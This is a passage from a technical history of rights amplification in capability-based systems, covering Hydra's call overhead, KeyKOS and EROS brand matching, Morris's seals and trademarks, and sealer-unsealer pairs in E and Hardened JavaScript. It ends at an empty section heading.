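Calling a procedure on Hydra was slow. Wulf and colleagues warned in 1974 against using it for simple subroutines, such as one that computes a sine. A year later, Cohen and Jefferson reported that programmers used protected procedures only when they needed a change of protection domain, or when a routine was so large that the overhead hardly mattered.

According to the 1981 book, Pat McGehearty timed the kernel's operations in the spring of 1977 while people's usual tools were running, including two text editors and a file-printing program. A procedure call took 69.8 milliseconds on average, enough time for about 15,000 instructions on that machine, and a return took another 42.9. Merge, which compares a capability with a template and produces the new one, averaged only 2.1 milliseconds, so amplification accounted for little of the total time. Most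 of the time went to setting up a new environment for each call, and creating an object alone took almost 30 milliseconds. Faster processors and better code later reduced a call to between 20 and 30 milliseconds.

Amplification could not restore certain rights, which made some of this overhead harder to avoid. When a caller withheld MDFYRTS or ENVRTS from a procedure, the kernel had to remove those rights from each of the procedure's own capabilities, so it had to copy them all. In that case, it could not give the new LNS only the arguments and a link to the original procedure.

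In one set of measurements, calls to the file system spent an average of 49 milliseconds in the file system's code and 89 milliseconds in the call mechanism. The file system's designers had expected calls to be slow, so they used them only for operations such as opening and closing files. For reading and writing, the user's program exchanged messages with a server process, and each request and reply together took about 14 milliseconds. But the server process kept its access to the file while the file was open, so avoiding slow calls brought back some of the standing permission that amplification was supposed to remove.

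Hydra met its main goal of letting ordinary users build operating system facilities. Several directory systems ran side by side without interfering. Six people designed the file system and three variants of its storage format in about fourteen person-days, and each of these systems took less than a person-month to write. In 1981, Wulf and colleagues reported that programmers regularly used rights checking and amplification to protect the representations of their own types, though more for good program structure than for security. Programmers seldom used the more elaborate protections, and Wulf and colleagues judged that ENVRTS was "probably not worth the bother".

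Programmers also made little use of the new-rights field. They gave most type managers' procedures every right, because this was easier than working out which ones were needed. The authors doubted that this did any harm, since users had to trust the manager anyway, and said that in a future system they would probably let amplification grant all rights automatically. StarOS, a later system, already did. The Datafile-List bug is a good argument against this view. A procedure that only lists a file does not need to modify it. If its programmer had left MDFYRTS out of the template, the kernel would have stopped the bug from damaging anyone's file, including the files of users who did not know about the bug.

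## Brand matching in KeyKOS and EROS

KeyKOS, an operating system from the early 1980s, lets a program regain full control of objects it created. A program called a domain creator puts its mark, or brand, in every object it makes. When someone gives the creator a reference to an object, it can check for its brand and, if it finds a match, get complete access.

Norman Hardy and his colleagues designed KeyKOS for a commercial computer service. According to Hardy's *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985), KeyKOS began running production applications on an IBM 4341 mainframe in January 1983. Hardy calls the design's principle mutual distrust in his patent, *Computer security system*. A user should be able to run a program without trusting its author, even if the author is one of the system's own programmers.

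### Three keys to the same domain

KeyKOS stores capabilities, called keys, in nodes of sixteen slots each, and ordinary data in pages. As with a C-list, a program refers to its keys by slot number, and only the kernel handles the keys themselves.

A domain, much like a process, runs a program and holds its keys. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes it as three nodes. One holds the keys that the program can use, and another holds the contents of its registers. The third, the root node, holds the keys that define the domain, such as the key to its memory, and includes the brand slot.

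Three sorts of key can point to the same root node:

| Key | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Start key | Send the domain a message, which the domain's program interprets |
| Service key | Read and replace the domain's working state, including the keys it holds |
| Node key | Fetch or store a key in any slot of the root node, including the brand slot |

Each key contains a pointer to its object and a tag for its type. To amplify a start key, a program has to get the kernel to issue another key with the same pointer and a stronger type.

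The holder of a start key cannot examine the domain's state or code. Each start key carries one byte of data, set when a holder of the service key requests the start key, and the kernel delivers this byte with every message sent through it. A mailbox's program could therefore accept both send and receive requests through Sandy's start key, but only send requests through Fred's.

In KeyKOS, each mailbox would naturally be its own domain. Redell had considered this design, a small protected program for each object, as a way to avoid a private table. When Fred sends a message, the mailbox's own code stores it without amplification. Amplification becomes useful when one program has to work on the contents of two mailboxes, a case Redell found awkward.

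### The domain tool and the domain creator

Hardy calls the domain tool, an object inside the kernel, the primitive rights amplification mechanism of KeyKOS. It accepts two requests:

- Given a node key to a node, it returns a service key for that node.
- Given a start key or service key to a domain, together with a key that matches the domain's brand, it returns a node key to the domain's root.

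To reach the root from a start key, a program therefore needs the tool as well as both keys.

Domain creators use the tool on behalf of other programs. To make a domain, a creator does the following:

1. It accepts a key to a space bank, a program that allocates storage, and gets new nodes from it.
2. It puts its own unique key in the brand slot of the root node, which it can do because it has the node key.
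3. It uses the domain tool to get a service key and returns this to its client.

The client then installs a program and other necessary parts, orders a start key, and gives that to the object's users.

The creator will also take a start key to an existing domain and return the service key, if the brand shows that it made the domain. Two uses of the tool are enough for this. If r is the root node and b is the creator's brand, the steps are:

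(r, start) + b → (r, node) → (r, service)

The creator returns a service key rather than the node key because anyone with a node key to even one mailbox's root could copy the brand out of it. The service key must not reveal the brand, because many domains hold their own service keys. Rajunas and colleagues describe the service key as giving access to only some of the root's slots.

The brand also has to be hard to obtain elsewhere. KeyKOS has number keys, which contain a number, and a kernel object that makes any number key on request. A number key would be a poor brand because another program could make the same key. A key to an object that only the creator can reach doesn't have this problem.

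Other systems use the word "brand" differently. In the language E, it is the identity shared by a sealer and its unsealer, the objects that lock and unlock values. Brittle Kernel is a separate kernel design, and its *About Keys* defines a brand as a 64-bit value inside each key that lets two keys to the same object behave differently. The closest KeyKOS equivalent to that value is the data byte in a start key.

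### A start key from a stranger

Suppose a manager has made all its mailboxes with one domain creator and offers to merge one mailbox into another. A stranger sends the manager a start key, k, and asks it to copy the messages from k's mailbox into a new one.

1. The manager accepts k into one of its slots. It can't tell from k what sort of object is on the other end.
2. It passes k to its domain creator and requests the service key.
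3. The creator gives k and its brand to the domain tool, which compares the brand with the key in the domain's brand slot.
4. The two match, so the creator gets a node key, uses it to get a service key, and returns that to the manager.
5. The manager uses the service key to fetch the key to the mailbox's memory, and copies the messages.

Brand matching lets the manager check whether the object is a mailbox without running any of the object's code. If the manager instead sent a message through k to ask, any program could reply yes, and a hostile one might never reply. The usual way to call a domain in KeyKOS suspends the caller until a reply arrives, so the manager could wait forever.

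A forged mailbox fails at the third step because its brand slot contains the key of whichever creator made it, so the manager gets no service key. This happens even if the stranger has written a program that answers every message exactly as a mailbox would, or has installed a copy of the real mailbox program. To change the brand, the stranger would need both the manager's brand and a node key to the forgery's root.

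A mailbox from another manager's creator also fails, even if nothing is wrong with it. The first manager can still send it messages, like any other user, but cannot open it.

The match can also fail for one of the manager's own mailboxes if the stranger's key leads to it indirectly. Rajunas and colleagues recommend indirection for revoking access. The owner gives out a key to an intermediate object that forwards messages, and destroys that object to cut off access. Ordinary users need not notice the difference, but the domain tool checks the intermediate object's brand. If Sandy gives Fred such a key, the manager won't recognize it as a key to her mailbox unless the manager's own creator made the intermediate object.

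A successful match doesn't establish what the person presenting the key may do. Suppose Fred sends the manager his send-only key to Sandy's mailbox and asks it to put her messages in his own mailbox. The brand matches because Sandy's mailbox is genuine, so if the manager checks nothing else, Fred can read her mail. The manager has to check Fred's rights separately, which it can do by sending a query through his start key. The mailbox's program receives the key's data byte along with the query and can reply that this key allows only sending. The manager can rely on this answer if it can also identify the program the mailbox runs.

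The manager's timing also matters. A start key delivers a message only when the domain is ready for one, so messages from different users don't interrupt each other. But a service key bypasses the domain's program and its queue. If the manager opens the mailbox while it is storing a message, the manager may copy an inconsistent set of messages.

### Who can open a domain

Only domain creators hold a key to the domain tool. Hardy explains that this rule is meant to limit the number of programs that know how domains are built from nodes, but it also makes amplification easier to audit. Users get their creators from a trusted program called the "domain creator creator". Each creator can open only domains with its own brand, so an auditor can find out who can amplify a start key to a mailbox by looking for programs that hold a key to the mailbox creator.

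An auditor who wants to know everyone with access to a mailbox also has to account for programs that may already have a service key to it. Space banks can get a node key to any node they control, so a dishonest bank could read the mailbox's keys and its brand. Rajunas and colleagues include the official space bank and the domain creator creator in the trusted part of the system. The trusted code outside the kernel came to 25,000 lines, as much as the kernel.

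Clients choose which bank supplies the nodes for a new domain, so a client could provide a program that imitates a bank and keeps copies of the node keys it gives out. With those keys, the client could read the brand from the new domain and install it in the root of a different domain, producing a forgery that passes the match. A creator therefore needs a way to check that the bank is genuine before using its nodes.

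Keepers also get access to domains. A keeper is a program that the kernel calls when an error occurs, such as an arithmetic overflow. The kernel gives it a service key to the domain that failed so it can repair the problem. A keeper for a region of memory similarly gets a node key to that region. Rajunas and colleagues call this rights amplification, but it differs from brand matching because the keeper doesn't combine two things it holds. It gets the stronger key because someone with control of the domain had installed it as the keeper. This seems closer to arranging in advance to hand over a right. Auditors still need to know about it, especially since the KeyKOS debugger runs as a keeper.

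Programs can copy and pass on KeyKOS keys freely, so the designers planned to use a security administrator and a database of connections between objects to track who held them. In 1986, the administrator did not exist yet, and the database was only a prototype.

### Marking the maker instead of the type

Hydra's templates match an object's type, whereas KeyKOS matches the domain creator that made it. For example, two companies could run the same mailbox program on KeyKOS but use different domain creators. Hardy would treat their mailboxes as objects of the same type because they are domains that run the same program, but neither company could open the other's.

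This limits the damage if one company's manager is dishonest. It also makes cooperation harder, since one manager can't merge mailboxes from both companies unless it has access to both creators.

A brand identifies a domain's creator but not the program inside the domain. A new domain comes without a program, and the creator's client can install any program in it. If a manager uses the same creator for mailboxes and calendars, it can't tell from a match which of the two it has opened. The manager can avoid this by using a separate creator for each type.

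A more serious problem arises if another program gets a key to the mailbox creator. That program could open existing mailboxes. It could also make a domain with the right brand and a hostile program inside, which the manager would accept as its own. Hydra had separate templates for creating and amplifying, but in KeyKOS the creator's key allows both, so a manager that wants to let the public create mailboxes has to put another program in front of the creator.

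### Factories that check other factories

KeyKOS programmers mostly used factories for this purpose. A factory is an object that creates domains with a program already installed. Rajunas and colleagues explain that changing one of these domains requires the consent of both the domain's owner and the factory's owner. Brand matching could enforce this rule because opening the domain requires both a start key to it, which the domain's owner has, and access to the domain creator, which the factory's owner controls.

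Factories also help people who don't trust each other work together. One person owns a secret algorithm and wants others to use it without copying it. Another wants to run it on confidential data, but fears that the program will send the data to the algorithm's owner. The algorithm's owner builds a factory and gives the data's owner a key to it. The data's owner can then have the factory make a domain, using storage from his own space bank, and run the algorithm there.

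Before doing so, he passes the factory's key to a factory of his own, which checks for holes, meaning keys that could let the new domain affect something outside it. For example, the check would reject the algorithm's factory if it had a key to its owner's space bank, because the factory's products could use that bank to store stolen data. Sense keys are acceptable because they allow only reading, and everything a program fetches through one is also read-only.

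The checking factory must be able to recognize genuine factories, because a malicious program could imitate one and report that it has no holes. It must also see which keys the other factory contains, which an ordinary start key does not allow. Rajunas and colleagues write that it knows "exactly where to look to find keys", but they don't explain how it gets access. Brand matching would meet both needs if one creator made all the factories, since it would reject imitations and open real ones. The trusted code included a single program for creating factories, which fits this explanation.

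A factory can contain keys to other factories, so the check has to cover those too. Hardy's patent describes a comparison to detect forbidden keys that a factory can use "directly or indirectly". A fake factory that passed the check at any level could hide a hole from every check above it.

Even a perfect check of the keys would not stop every leak, because programs on KeyKOS could signal to each other through timing, for instance by keeping a shared service busy or leaving it free. Rajunas and colleagues accepted this, but expected other activity on the machine to obscure such signals.

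### EROS, CapROS and Coyotos

Jonathan Shapiro and his collaborators built EROS, a successor to KeyKOS, at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1990s. It kept much of the design but changed the names. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro 2004) calls domains "processes" and describes constructors, which serve the same purpose as KeyKOS's factories. Nodes grew from 16 slots to 32. EROS still built processes out of nodes and used start capabilities to send them messages.

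EROS appears to have kept the brand. *Research*, a set of background notes for the newer operating system capOS, lists a brand key among the slots of an EROS process and describes it as an identity for authentication. These notes are weaker evidence than Shapiro's own account, and they wrongly give KeyKOS nodes 32 slots, but a brand slot fits Shapiro's description of the rest of the design. EROS used authentication to check sources of storage, which would protect against the imitation bank described above.

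An EROS constructor tests the capabilities that a new process will start with. If it finds none that could leak information, the process can initially communicate only with the client that requested it and can get further access only from that client. Shapiro explains that the test treats a capability to another constructor as safe if that constructor's products are also confined. The test therefore has to distinguish a real constructor from an imitation, as in KeyKOS.

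In EROS, one program, the metaconstructor, builds every constructor, so identifying a constructor's maker works as well as identifying its type. This largely removes the disadvantages of a maker's mark. Users have to trust both the metaconstructor and the space bank because they are part of the system from the beginning.

EROS also let one process implement several objects. A brand on the process would identify where the process came from but not which of its objects a capability refers to. A manager would need to get that information from the process or the capability.

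The CapROS project describes its system as a continuation of EROS, led by Charles Landau, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on KeyKOS security. SourceForge lists it as experimental, with versions for Intel's IA-32 and for ARM9 processors. CapROS probably recognizes objects the same way EROS does, since it continues from the EROS code.

Coyotos, Shapiro's next system, made larger changes. According to capOS, he started it around 2004 and never finished it. In a December 2025 online discussion titled *Describing coyotos*, Shapiro wrote that he was working on a book about the system. He listed processes and communication endpoints as kernel objects with no direct equivalent in hardware.

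In his 2004 talk, Shapiro explained that EROS represented processes as nodes because the part of a process's state relevant to the kernel consists of capabilities. He added that EROS also needed this representation to save the whole system's state to disk, and that a system that didn't do this would not need to represent processes as nodes. KeyKOS's domain tool depends on this representation because a successful match returns a node key to the domain's root. If a process is not made of nodes, a brand can still identify its maker, but the match has to return a capability for the process itself, so the creator would no longer hold a node key as an intermediate step.

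Shapiro also changed how programs store capabilities. In *Hardware Coyotos variant?*, another discussion from December 2025, he wrote that programs in the KeyKOS family could not keep capabilities in ordinary memory, which he called a painful limitation. This made it hard to pass capabilities as arguments to library routines. EROS and later systems added special pages for capabilities, mainly so that a program could have one stack for data and another for capabilities. Shapiro thought this was easier to work with than the KeyKOS arrangement, though still far from easy. He considered it the best he could do without changing the hardware.

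## Morris's seals, trademarks and access keys

Hydra and KeyKOS leave amplification to the kernel. Morris's *Protection in Programming Languages* (1973) put it in the language instead. Any programmer could create a matched pair of functions, one to seal a value and one to open it.

Morris was more concerned with programming mistakes than with spying. He argued that a programmer might as well treat any undebugged program, even one he wrote himself, as the work of a malicious enemy. He wanted programmers to be able to prove that their code works by reading only that code, regardless of what other programs surround it. His examples are in GEDANKEN, a small language designed by John Reynolds, in which a program can store a procedure or pass it on like any other value, but can learn about it only by calling it.

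### Intervals represented as pairs

Morris's first long example is a routine that creates a private table and returns three procedures for using it. Procedures like these already give a good deal of protection. He calls an object local to a region of program text if no expression outside that region ever has the object as its value. To prove that the table is local, the programmer checks that the region never passes it to an outside procedure, returns it to an outside caller or assigns it to an outside variable. The programmer can then prove that the table stays sorted.

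Like Redell's one program per mailbox, this has trouble with operations on two objects. Morris's next example includes such an operation. A programmer wants to offer intervals of numbers to the public and represents each one as a pair. Createint(x, y) puts the smaller number first, Min and Max return the two endpoints, and Sum adds two intervals, so (1, 3) and (2, 5) give (3, 8). Anyone who receives an interval from these procedures has an ordinary pair and can misuse it. Morris lists three kinds of violation:

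- **Alteration** is changing an object without using the procedures provided. A pair of plain numbers in GEDANKEN cannot change, but a mailbox's segment can.
- **Discovery** is examining an object directly, for example by taking the first number of the pair without calling Min.
- **Impersonation** is giving a procedure an object that its programmer never meant it to accept. If someone calls Max with the pair (9, 2), it returns 2.

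Alteration and impersonation can make the programmer's own procedures fail or run forever. Checking every argument sometimes takes too long. Morris gives the example of sets stored as sorted lists. A binary search finds an item quickly, but only if the list is sorted. Checking the order requires reading every element, and the procedure could find the item in that same pass.

Morris thought discovery posed no direct threat to the programmer, and he left subtler considerations aside. One appears in the mailbox example, where Fred harms Molly by reading her mail even if the mailbox manager keeps working perfectly. Morris also admitted that breaking the rules can be useful. For example, someone might use Sum to add complex numbers, which are pairs too.

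### Createseal, Seal and Unseal

Morris proposed a public function called Createseal to prevent all three violations. Each call returns a pair of functions, Sealᵢ and Unsealᵢ, where i is a serial number that changes every time. Sealᵢ(x) produces a new object, x′, and every operation on x′ except Unsealᵢ causes an error. Unsealᵢ(x′) returns x if Sealᵢ produced x′ and otherwise causes an error. Programs can still store x′ and pass it around. In a footnote, Morris suggested that Createseal could instead return a lock and a key, for use with public Seal and Unseal functions.

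In simplified notation, the interval procedures become:

```
(Seal, Unseal) = Createseal()

Createint(x, y) = Seal(x, y) if x ≤ y, otherwise Seal(y, x)
Min(p)          = first number of Unseal(p)
Max(p)          = second number of Unseal(p)
Sum(p, q)       = Seal(a1 + b1, a2 + b2)
                  where (a1, a2) = Unseal(p)
                  and   (b1, b2) = Unseal(q)
```

The programmer publishes the four interval procedures but keeps Seal and Unseal private. One Unseal works on every interval, so Sum can open both of its arguments, the case that Redell found awkward.

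Unsealing is rights amplification when the sealed value is a capability. A mailbox manager could seal a capability for each mailbox's segment and give Sandy the sealed box for hers. She cannot use the capability inside, and the manager can unseal it only when someone presents the box. In Hydra and KeyKOS, users hold a weaker reference that the kernel strengthens, whereas here Sandy holds the full capability, but sealed.

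A box has no rights bits. The manager could seal the segment's capability together with a list of permitted operations, so that Sandy's box includes {send, receive} and Fred's only {send}. But Sandy would have to ask the manager to make Fred's weaker box, whereas she could make a weaker version of an ordinary capability herself.

### What the programmer can rely on

Morris's authentication guarantee is that Unseal returns only values that were once passed to Seal. So if every value passed to Seal has a property p, every value Unseal returns has it too. To prove that all these values have p, the programmer assumes that p holds for everything Unseal returns, then shows that it holds for everything the code passes to Seal.

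For intervals, p holds when the value is a pair of numbers, the first no greater than the second. Createint ensures this by ordering its arguments. In Sum, the assumption gives a1 ≤ a2 and b1 ≤ b2, so a1 + b1 ≤ a2 + b2. No other procedure calls Seal, so the proof is complete and Max never needs to check its argument.

The proof is simple because the numbers in a pair can't change. If Sandy kept a direct capability for her mailbox's segment, she could overwrite the message counter after the manager had sealed it, and Unseal would return the right segment with the wrong contents. A manager that seals changeable objects therefore has to make sure nobody else can change them.

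*Cerisier* (2026), a logic for proving properties of programs on capability machines, has a similar rule. It covers the sealed capabilities of CHERI, a hardware capability design, and traces the idea to Morris. Anyone who shares sealed values with an adversary must show that the values have an agreed property, and can then assume that any values the adversary returns with the same seal have it too.

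The privacy guarantee covers only access to the sealed object. If Unseal is local to a region of the program, giving the box to every other program does not give them access to the object inside. The published procedures can still reveal information about the object. For example, Min and Max together reveal both numbers in an interval, so the seal hides only how the programmer stored them.

### Trademarks and access keys

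Authentication depends on controlling Seal, and privacy on controlling Unseal. Morris therefore considered what happens if the programmer publishes one of the two functions.

If Unseal is public, sealing provides only authentication. Morris offered a more convenient way to do this, called a trademark. Createtrademark returns a function Markᵢ and a serial number i. Markᵢ(x) returns an object that behaves exactly like x but bears trademark i, and anyone can call Trademarklist to see which marks an object has. Morris compares this to the mark of Underwriters' Laboratories on an electrical device. A buyer can trust that the device is safe without testing it, and nobody needs to hide how it works.

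Publishing Seal instead preserves only privacy. Anyone can put seal number i on an object and leave it in a public place, knowing that only programs with Unsealᵢ can get at it, but those programs can't assume anything about the object. A broker, a trusted program that holds credentials for AI agents, could publish its sealing function so that any service could send it a credential.

Morris likens this arrangement to the access keys that Lampson described in 1969. In Lampson's example, Jones wants to let Smith use a file called ALPHA, so he adds the name SMITH to the file's access list. Smith's computation holds SMITH\*, a protected object containing the same string, and the system grants access if the two match. Jones needs only the name, which Smith can shout across the room, and not SMITH\* itself. For a group, the system can create a new key, GROUP\*, which members can copy into their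 own directories. In practice, Lampson expected keys to contain numbers of perhaps 64 bits, enough that the system would never have to reuse one.

Lampson's paper also has an example of privacy without authentication. In another way of sharing files, each user has a transfer directory that anyone can write to but only its owner can read. A malicious user can fill it with random capabilities, so the owner has to check that he received the right one.

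| Mechanism | Who may seal or mark | Who may unseal or check | What the recipient can conclude | What the sender can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Holders of Seal | Holders of Unseal | A holder of Seal sealed the contents | Only holders of Unseal can open the box |
| Trademark | Holders of Mark | Anyone | A holder of Mark marked the object | Nothing about who will examine it |
| Access key | Anyone | Holders of Unseal | Nothing about who sealed the contents | Only holders of Unseal can open the box |

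A trademark prevents impersonation but not discovery or alteration, since a marked object still works like the original. An access key prevents outsiders from examining or altering a box's contents, but anyone can seal a fake object. None of the three mechanisms identifies the program that presents the object. If Fred gets a copy of Sandy's box, the manager will open it for him as it would for her.

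### Building seals from trademarks

Morris showed that a language with trademarks doesn't need seals as a separate feature. His version of Createseal makes two trademarks and a private object called Password, which bears trademark 2. In simplified form, the two functions it returns are:

```
Seal(x)   = Mark1(a procedure that takes p and returns x
                  if p bears trademark 2, otherwise an error)
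Unseal(y) = y(Password) if y bears trademark 1, otherwise an error
```

The box is a procedure that returns x only when called with an object bearing trademark 2. Password is the only such object, and only Unseal can supply it. Before giving Password to a procedure, Unseal checks for trademark 1, which shows that Seal made the procedure. Without this check, an attacker could pass Unseal a procedure that saves a copy of its argument, and then use the stolen Password to open every genuine box. The procedures that Seal makes check Password's trademark and then discard Password.

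Since this construction reduced efficiency only slightly, Morris was inclined to drop seals as a basic feature, "invoking Occam's razor". He also found trademarks more flexible. A complex number might have four trademarks, showing that it is a pair, represents a point in the plane, uses Cartesian form, and is a complex number. A routine that prints pairs checks only for the pair trademark. With seals, the number would be sealed four times, one layer inside another, and the printing routine would need several Unseal functions and a way to tell which to use at each layer.

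Morris acknowledged that the argument from flexibility applies only when there is nothing to hide. A trademark on a mailbox's segment would prove that the manager made the segment, but Fred could still read Molly's messages. Type managers in a capability system usually need seals, whether the language provides them directly or programmers build them from trademarks.

### Whether authentication and privacy are independent

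Morris believed that authentication was "orthogonal" to limiting access. He said he based this belief on intuition and on the difficulty of simulating authentication with access control.

Authentication and privacy are separate guarantees, since a trademark gives authentication without privacy and an access key gives privacy without authentication. The mechanisms are less independent because, as Morris pointed out, a trademark is useful only if access to the Mark function is limited. Otherwise anyone could mark anything. Limiting access does not always require authentication, though. The procedures in his table example hide the table without any marks.

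To test the claim, Morris tried to build trademarks using only GEDANKEN's private variables. His program keeps every marked object in a protected list, together with its trademarks, and gives users a unique name for it. They call a function named Get to retrieve the object. Morris found two faults:

- The unique names are GEDANKEN references, which the language presumably marks in some way already, so the program starts with the protection it is supposed to create. He could have used integers instead, but anyone can produce an integer, so no marked object could then be local.
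- The program searches the list on every access, and the list keeps marked objects in memory after everyone else has finished with them.

The storage problem says little about whether the two notions are independent, since a better data structure could solve it.

A simpler construction avoids the list. Seal and Unseal share a private variable, V. Seal(x) returns a box, which is a procedure that copies x into V when called. Unseal(b) empties V, calls b and returns whatever is then in V, or an error if V is still empty. An impostor procedure can't write to V directly. It can call a genuine box, but then Unseal returns that box's contents, which still came from Seal. No other program can read V, so the contents remain private. As long as calls don't overlap, the pair meets both of Morris's guarantees without trademarks or a list. Publishing Unseal turns the pair into a trademark system, except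 that users have to open an object before using it, which Morris considered a minor inconvenience.

This weakens his evidence considerably, because a programmer can build authentication from procedures and one private variable. His complaint about references still holds in part, because the language must prevent programs from forging a reference to V, just as a capability kernel must prevent them from forging capabilities. With that protection, access control is enough to build authentication.

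### From seals to abstract types and back

Sumii and Pierce (2004), in *A Bisimulation for Dynamic Sealing*, describe the idea's later history as "birth, death, and rebirth". In another 1973 paper, Morris proposed a static version that restricts how programs use seals at module boundaries. A compiler can check the restricted pattern, so the running program doesn't have to seal anything. Other researchers got a similar effect with abstract types, such as those in the language CLU. The compiler knows that an interval is a pair but rejects any code outside the module that treats it as one.

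Morris's ideas influenced work on types and modules. In 1974, Reynolds introduced a typed calculus, now called System F, to formalize a view of types that he called somewhat similar to Morris's. *Early experience with Mesa* says that Morris's concerns about protection particularly influenced the modules of the Mesa language.

For some programs, seals and abstract types are interchangeable. In *Signed and sealed*, Wadler and Yallop compare a seal to a physical seal on a product, and an abstract type to a licence that forbids opening it. They proved that a program can automatically translate definitions from one style to the other without changing how the definitions behave. Their proof covers only a fixed number of seals, all known when the compiler checks the program, whereas Morris's Createseal can make new ones while the program runs.

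Static checking also works only if the compiler checks all the code that might misuse an object. Sumii and Pierce say dynamic sealing returned because of programs that run on several machines or store data for later use. Sealing also behaves like ideal encryption, in which only someone with the key can read a message, so the same theory helps researchers study cryptographic protocols.

Sumii and Pierce developed a way to prove that a seal hides how a module represents its data. Their example is two modules for complex numbers, one storing Cartesian coordinates and the other a length and an angle. If the seals work, any surrounding program behaves the same with either module. The method pairs up corresponding values and checks that no operation available outside the modules can distinguish them.

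Even letting outsiders test whether two sealed values are equal can reveal how a module represents complex numbers. They can multiply zero by −1 and compare the result with the original zero. The Cartesian module gives equal values, but the polar module may store the two zeros with different angles, so the test fails. Sumii and Pierce fix this by storing zero in only one way.

In 2000, Pierce and Sumii conjectured that sealing could fully replace System F's abstract types. They proposed a compiler from System F to an untyped language with seals, and expected that if no System F code could tell two programs apart, no code in the untyped language could tell their compiled versions apart. Matthews and Ahmed, in *Parametric Polymorphism through Run-Time Sealing*, reported a related proof for programs that combine System F with an untyped language, but researchers later found a flaw in the proof.

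Devriese, Patrignani and Piessens (2022), in *Two Parametricities versus Three Universal Types*, disproved the conjecture with a counterexample they first presented at a 2018 conference. They also concluded that Matthews and Ahmed's theorem was wrong, not just its proof. The counterexample uses a universal type, which can store a value of any type and give it back. In System F, every attempt to store and recover a value this way runs forever, so a program that does this is indistinguishable from one that simply loops. In the untyped language, surrounding code can supply a universal type that works, so the first program finishes and the second does not.

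Devriese and colleagues suggest that the underlying difference is scope. System F confines a value of an abstract type to the part of the program where that type has a name, while a sealed value can be passed outside it, stored and returned later. The result doesn't affect Morris's two guarantees, and a capability system needs sealed values that can be used like this. Fred must be able to keep his sealed mailbox reference for a year, or give it to a colleague whose program the manager's compiler has never processed.

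## Sealer-unsealer pairs in E and Hardened JavaScript

Object-capability languages turned Morris's seals into a working pattern, the sealer-unsealer pair. In these languages, every reference to an object is a capability, and a program can affect an object only by calling it. In Karp's *Comparing capability systems* (2026), an online discussion, E's designer Mark Miller lists a series of such languages that starts with Morris's 1973 work in GEDANKEN and includes Jonathan Rees's W7, E, the later language Monte, and Hardened JavaScript.

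### Rees's accounts

*A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus* (Rees 1996) describes W7, a security kernel for Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Rees showed that ordinary procedures give much of the protection of a capability kernel. A procedure can use the objects its creator gave it and those a caller passes in, but nothing else. To let programs recognize their own objects, Rees added an operation called new-seal, which returns three procedures. One seals an object in a box, one unseals it, and one tests whether a box came from that sealer without opening it.

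Rees's example is an accounting office. The new-account procedure makes a memory cell containing a balance of zero and gives it to the client in a sealed box. The transfer procedure opens two boxes, checks that the paying account has enough money, and changes both balances. He warned against publishing the unsealing procedure, because clients could use it to set any balance they liked.

The seals can't prevent a different error in this program, which never checks that the amount is positive. A client with two empty accounts can transfer −30 from one to the other. The paying account then has 30 and the receiving account has −30, so the client can spend the 30 and abandon the debt.

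Rees first built seals from a private list that paired each box with its contents. Like Morris's list, it was slow to search and kept the system from ever deleting the objects in it, so he wanted the kernel to provide seals instead. He also argued that procedures alone would not work as boxes, because a recipient can test a procedure only by calling it, and a counterfeit can pass any test by calling a genuine box and returning the result.

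### The interface

E has the pair built in, according to C2 Wiki. Monte has a function, makeBrandPair, that creates a matched sealer and unsealer:

```
def [sealer, unsealer] := makeBrandPair("mailbox")
def box := sealer.seal(segment)           # anyone may hold the box
unsealer.unseal(box)                      # returns segment
sealer.getBrand() == unsealer.getBrand()  # true
```

The name "mailbox" only helps with debugging, and two unrelated pairs can share it. The brand shows that a sealer and an unsealer belong together, but it can't open a sealed box. A program can seal any object, and the holder of the unsealer can open the box at any later time.

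Spritely Institute's *Sealers* documents a similar facility in Goblins, a Scheme library for distributed programs. A function returns a sealer, an unsealer and a separate checking capability, like Rees's three procedures. A mailbox manager could give the checker to a program that delivers boxes. The program could then reject fake boxes without being able to open real ones.

C2 Wiki lists other uses for the pairs, such as tracking responsibility, as the Horton protocol does, and requiring a quorum. For a quorum of two, a programmer could seal a value with one brand and then seal the resulting box with another, so that recovering the value requires both unsealers.

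### A box that fills a shared variable

Programmers often build the pair with a private variable shared by the boxes and the unsealer, as in the alternative to Morris's list. dckc (2011), in *ocap money in scala*, uses this method in a Scala version of a money example from E. In JavaScript it looks like this:

```
function makeBrandPair() {
  let shared = null;            // private to this pair

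  function seal(payload) {
    return harden(() => {       // the box is a function
      shared = { payload };     // calling it copies the payload here
    });
  }

  function unseal(box) {
    shared = null;              // discard anything left over
    box();                      // a genuine box fills the variable
    const found = shared;
    shared = null;              // leave nothing behind
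    if (found === null) throw Error("not a box of this brand");
    return found.payload;
  }

  return harden({ seal, unseal });
}
```

Hardened JavaScript's harden function makes an object and everything reachable through its properties read-only. The extra braces around the payload let unseal distinguish a box that contains null from a forged box that never filled the variable.

Anyone who holds a genuine box can call it directly, which leaves its payload in the variable. Suppose a faulty program does this with Fred's mailbox box, and Mallory, an attacker, then gives the manager a function that does nothing. If unseal did not clear the variable first, it would return Fred's segment as if it had come from Mallory's box.

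Clearing the variable again after reading it protects against re-entrant calls, in which a function is called again before an earlier call has finished. For example, Mallory's forged box might call Fred's program to make it send a message. Fred's program then gives its own box to the manager, which opens it before the call to Mallory's box has returned. Without the second clearing, Fred's segment would still be in the variable when that call returned, and the manager would accept Mallory's box as genuine.

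Mallory can also write a box that calls genuine boxes she holds. If it always calls the same one, she gains little, since she could have presented that box herself. But it can call one genuine box the first time it is opened and a different one the second time, so a manager that opens it once to check it and again to use it may get two different mailboxes. The manager should open the box once and keep the result.

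A forged box can also run forever, so the manager that calls it may never finish. dckc's version reduces this danger by checking that the argument belongs to the brand's own box class before calling it.

These protections assume that no other program can use the variable between calling the box and reading the result. If one thread opens Mallory's forged box while another opens Fred's, Fred's segment may arrive in the variable just before the first thread reads it. Stefan and Mitchell show in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* that some patterns that are secure in a sequential program become vulnerable in a distributed one. They demonstrate an attack on sealer-unsealer pairs in a distributed subset of E and provide a fix.

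JavaScript avoids this race within a single program because it runs the code for each event to completion before handling the next, as *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, by Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, explains. Re-entrant calls are still possible, so the code above needs both clearings. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, by Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, develops a logic for proving that such patterns work.

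### A table with weak keys

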